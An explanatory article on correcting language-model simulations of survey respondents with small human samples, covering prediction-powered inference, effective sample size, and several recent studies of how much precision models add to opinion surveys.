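A distorted language model can still be useful if researchers measure its error and correct for it. The error changes with the question, the group and the wording, so researchers have to measure it on real people for each question they study. They can then combine a small human survey with many simulated answers. This removes the model's average error, whether it came from the corpus or from alignment tuning. The model adds more precision when its answers follow the differences between people more closely.

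### One correction does not fit every question

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 language models could estimate various populations' answers to 961 questions from seven survey programmes. Half of the best model's squared error came from the tenth of the questions it estimated worst. A single correction for all questions would therefore be far too small for some of them.

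A second model cannot replace the human data either. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that either is right. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general method for correcting a model's predictions with a small set of real measurements. For averages, the method is the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposed the method to sociologists as a way to combine human subjects with language models.

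The researcher surveys n people and also obtains descriptions of N others from the same population, for example from census records. The model predicts an answer for everyone in both sets. The estimate of the population's average answer is:

(1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

Here yᵢ is a surveyed person's answer, f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction from that person's description, and f(x̃ⱼ) is its prediction for someone the researcher did not survey. The first term is the average prediction over the large unsurveyed set. The second is the average difference between human answers and predictions in the small surveyed set.

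Suppose 30 percent of 500 people surveyed agree that men make better political leaders. An aligned model given descriptions of the same people predicts 21 percent, which is 9 points too low. It predicts 20 percent for 10,000 other people. Adding the 9 points gives an estimate of 29 percent for that larger group.

The estimate differs from the survey's 30 percent because the model predicted slightly more agreement among the 500 than among the 10,000. This suggests that the survey happened to reach a few too many people who were likely to agree. The model's predictions partly correct for this chance error, while the human answers correct the model's bias.

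The estimate is unbiased even if the model is badly biased. Let m be the true average and a be the average the model would predict for the whole population. Over many repetitions, the first term averages a and the second averages m − a, so their sum averages m whatever a is. If further tuning lowered every prediction by 10 points, the first term would fall by 10 and the second would rise by 10, so the estimate would not change. The proof requires that both sets of people come from the same population and that nobody trained the model on the surveyed people's answers.

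### How many people is the model worth?

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, and a poor model can make it less precise than the human survey alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ:

human average + λ × (average prediction for the N people − average prediction for the n people)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The two averages in the brackets are equal in expectation, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the best weight as the covariance of answers and predictions divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the predictions. With that weight, the variance of the estimate is:

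(σ²/n)(1 − ρ²N/(N + n))

σ² is the variance of people's answers, n is the number of people surveyed and N is the number of simulated cases. ρ is the correlation, across people, between a person's real answer and the model's prediction for that person. The human survey alone has a variance of σ²/n, so the second bracket is the fraction that remains after adding the model.

Dividing n by that fraction gives the effective sample size, the number of people a survey without the model would need for the same precision. With 500 people, 10,000 simulated cases and a correlation of 0.6, the fraction is 1 − 0.36 × 0.952, or 0.657, and 500 ÷ 0.657 is about 761. The last column below shows the 95 percent margin of error for a question on which 30 percent of people agree:

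| Correlation | Effective sample size | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 520 | 3.9 |
| 0.4 | 590 | 3.7 |
| 0.6 | 761 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1,280 | 2.5 |

Simulating more people hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of simulated cases would raise the effective sample size only from 761 to 781. The weight λ matters much more. If the correlation is 0.2 and the predictions vary as much as the answers do, setting λ to 1 gives the 500 people an effective sample size of only 303.

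A shift in the average does no harm here, because adding the same amount to every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. Tuning can also squeeze all the predictions closer together in proportion without doing harm, since a larger λ stretches them out again. But if the model gives everyone the same answer, the two averages in the brackets cancel and leave only the human average, so the model adds nothing, even if its answer equals the true average. The method can therefore repair a shifted average but cannot restore lost variation between people. It also leaves the 10,000 simulated respondents unchanged, so a researcher who analysed them directly would still get distorted results.

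Researchers can correct some relations between opinions in the same way, because the share of people who hold two opinions is also an average. In the earlier example, 24 percent of a population agreed with both sexist statements, compared with 9 percent of simulated respondents, who answered each statement independently of the other. If the surveyed people responded to both statements, the researcher could score each person 1 for agreeing with both and 0 otherwise, then correct the 9 percent as before.

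### Repairing the model or calibrating the result

Neutral wording and training on survey percentages, as with SubPOP, are meant to make a model's answers resemble people's. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls such methods heuristic when researchers then treat the model as interchangeable with people. The researchers show that the model matches human answers in some cases, then rely on it alone in similar cases that have no human answers. Statistical calibration, which includes prediction-powered inference, instead uses human data from the study itself to adjust the result.

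Hullman and colleagues accept the heuristic approach for exploration, such as deciding which hypotheses to test on people, but not for confirming a hypothesis. Drawing on a 2025 econometric framework, they set out two conditions for using simulated answers without correction. The model must not have seen the study's questions or similar ones in training, because its accuracy on familiar questions may not extend to new ones. Its errors must also not change the averages the researcher uses to calculate the result.

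The second condition can fail even when a model is right on average. Suppose Democrats and Republicans donate equal amounts to a charity, but a model predicts $5 too much for Democrats and $5 too little for Republicans. If the groups are the same size, the overall average is correct, but the researcher finds a $10 gap that does not exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which predicted labels were 90 percent accurate, but the resulting 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. Checking for such errors requires the human data that the model's predictions were supposed to replace.

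Matching known findings is also weak evidence. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

Better prompts and training can still make calibration more precise by raising the correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers. The human sample then protects against any remaining errors.

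### Gains on real surveys

So far, language models have added little precision. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and coauthors combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. For a simple average, the formula gives that result when the correlation between human and predicted decisions is about 0.35.

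Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the method on 83 questions about opinions and health from two American surveys, with more than three million census records for each survey. The best language model increased the effective sample size for averages by less than 3 percent. Conventional statistical models trained on people's survey answers increased it by about 7 to 12 percent, but they need earlier answers to the same question. On self-rated health, GPT-5 mini did about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people, so a language model may be most useful when a question is new. Larger language models might do better, though the gains are also limited because people answer the same question differently on different days.

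*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski et al., 2026) found a much larger effect on bias. On two surveys about nutrition, politics and economics, simulated answers alone had a bias of 24 to 86 percent, and correction reduced it to below 5 percent. However, a random human sample would have been unbiased without the model. The model's contribution was to increase the effective sample size by up to 14 percent.

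In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) found that the best weight to give the model's answers was zero for 26 of 68 questions in a study of consumers and 40 of 133 in an American political survey. The model often gave nearly identical answers for everyone on divisive subjects such as vote choice, Ukraine and Gaza, where a political scientist would particularly want to know how people differ.

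Ye and Yoganarasimhan propose interviewing more people on the questions where the model helps least. If all interviews cost the same and all questions matter equally, the number of people per question should be proportional to the square root of σ²(1 − ρ²), where σ² is the variance of people's answers and ρ is the correlation between their answers and the model's. For two yes-or-no questions that each split people evenly, with correlations of 0 and 0.6, this assigns 556 of 1,000 interviews to the first question and 444 to the second. Researchers don't know the correlations before the survey, so the method predicts them from the wording of the questions and from past surveys. A wrong prediction wastes interviews but does not bias the results. Compared with a human survey that divides interviews equally among the questions, the procedure cut the mean squared error by 11.4 and 10.5 percent in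 the two datasets, mostly by changing how people were assigned to questions.

### Correcting a stated distribution

Prediction-powered inference needs predictions that differ between people, and tuning often makes simulated answers too uniform for this. Stated distributions survive tuning better, but a single one for the whole population gives everybody the same prediction and so adds nothing. Bang and colleagues use it differently, by counting the model as r extra respondents:

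(n × human share + r × model's share) ÷ (n + r)

The measure r is the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would have the same average squared error as the model's estimates. Across the 16 models, r ranged from 6 to 23 on older surveys and from 7 to 49 on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, a random sample of 49 people has a typical error of about 7 percentage points.

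Unlike prediction-powered inference, this method lets some of the model's bias into the result. If 30 percent of 500 respondents agree, and the model's estimate of 20 percent is given the weight of 49 respondents, the combined estimate is 29.1 percent. With only 25 respondents and the same rate of agreement, it would be 23.4 percent. Combining the two is more accurate on average over many questions but can be less accurate on any one of them.

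Human results helped much more when Bang and colleagues put them in the prompt. On 246 questions from weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 people on its own, 39 when the prompt included real results for three other questions from the same poll, and about 51 when it included results for half the poll. The largest gain was in estimates for groups such as women or young voters, where adding the question's overall result to the prompt raised the model's worth from 27 members of the group to 163. Much of the model's error was the same for the group as for the whole population, so the real overall result largely cancelled that part. The group results came from a single pollster in the weeks around an election, and the method isn't guaranteed to be unbiased.

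### What 74 people can fix

*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting, fine-tuning and statistical correction, which it calls rectification, using the same small pilot sample. The data came from 1,466 South Koreans who rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19 in May 2020. The study used 74 of them as the pilot and tested each method on the other 1,392. The models also received each person's demographics, thinking style and sources of information.

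Some prompts included examples from five pilot respondents. The model rated the 36 claims either all at once or one at a time. The researchers also fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3 8B on the pilot data. One wrote its answers as text, and the other used an added classifier to choose among the options.

The table concerns discernment, a person's average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. The first column shows how well each method reproduced discernment's correlations with 12 personal characteristics, where 1 is a perfect match. The second is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human distributions, so lower is better. The third is the correlation between simulated and real individuals.

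| Method | Relations | Distance | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Prompt with examples, all at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Prompt with examples, one at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned, text answers | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned, classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The fine-tuned classifier came first on all three measures, but only its lead on distance exceeded the margins of error. Its correlation of 0.37 means it accounts for just 14 percent of the variation between individuals. The other fine-tuned version did worse than the best simple prompt, so fine-tuning on a pilot does not guarantee improvement. Each result comes from one training run and one sample of 74 people.

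Rectification corrects averages, so Choi and colleagues tested it on the mean ratings. On a scale from 1 to 4, people gave the false claims an average of 2.04 and the true ones 3.13. With the simplest prompt, the model's averages were 1.77 and 3.45, and correction brought them much closer to the human ones, at 2.12 and 3.08. But with the one-at-a-time prompt that included examples, the model's averages were already 2.02 and 3.13, and correction moved them further away, to 2.11 and 3.07.

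All four prompts produced almost the same corrected figures, which suggests that nearly all the information came from the 74 people in the pilot. The formula also supports this, since even the best prompt, with a correlation of 0.31, would make the pilot only as informative as one with about 81 people for estimating average discernment. Correction mostly replaced the model's error with the pilot's sampling error, which improves the estimate only when the model's error is larger.

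Rectification did almost nothing for the fine-tuned models. The text version rated the false claims 1.57 before correction and 1.58 after. A model that has memorized the pilot's answers makes no errors on those 74 people, so there is no measured error to correct, however wrong the model is about everyone else. Researchers can avoid this by training on some people and measuring the error on others. Krsteski and colleagues recommend using most of a fixed human sample for correction. That is sensible for estimating averages, but someone who needs simulated individuals, which rectification does not produce, may still prefer fine-tuning.

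### Where correction fails

Correction is hardest for small groups. Among the 215 conservatives in the Korean data, the fine-tuned classifier's match on relations fell from 0.85 to 0.40 (margin of error 0 to 0.65). A pilot of 74 people would include about 11 conservatives, too few to measure the model's error for that group.

With so few people, even choosing λ is risky. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the claim in *PPI++* that its estimate is never worse than using the human data alone holds only for large samples. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.2 for 27 people and 0.33 for 11. Using the same people to choose λ and calculate the estimate can also make the confidence interval too narrow. Splitting the sample avoids this but raises the required correlation. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic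 Users?* (2026) gives no universal minimum for the human sample, because the number depends on the subgroup, how much its answers vary and other factors.

The human sample also has to represent the population. If a survey misses people who distrust institutions, the correction moves the model toward the views of those who took part. Wei and Zhu note that the method does not fix such gaps by itself.

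A new topic needs new human data, since an error measured on questions about immigration may not apply to questions about AI. The error also needs to be measured again when the model is updated, as when an update changed ChatGPT's simulated answers in July 2023. Suppose a researcher measured the error in June and simulated the 10,000 other people in July, after an update raised every prediction by 5 points. With λ at 1, the corrected estimate would be 5 points too high. To correct this, the researcher would have to run the surveyed people's descriptions through the new version too.

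A model's error remains unknown for surveys that nobody can run. Even if a historian measured a historical model's errors against the 1933 study of stereotypes, using them to correct the model's answers for 1913 would mean assuming that the errors were the same twenty years earlier.
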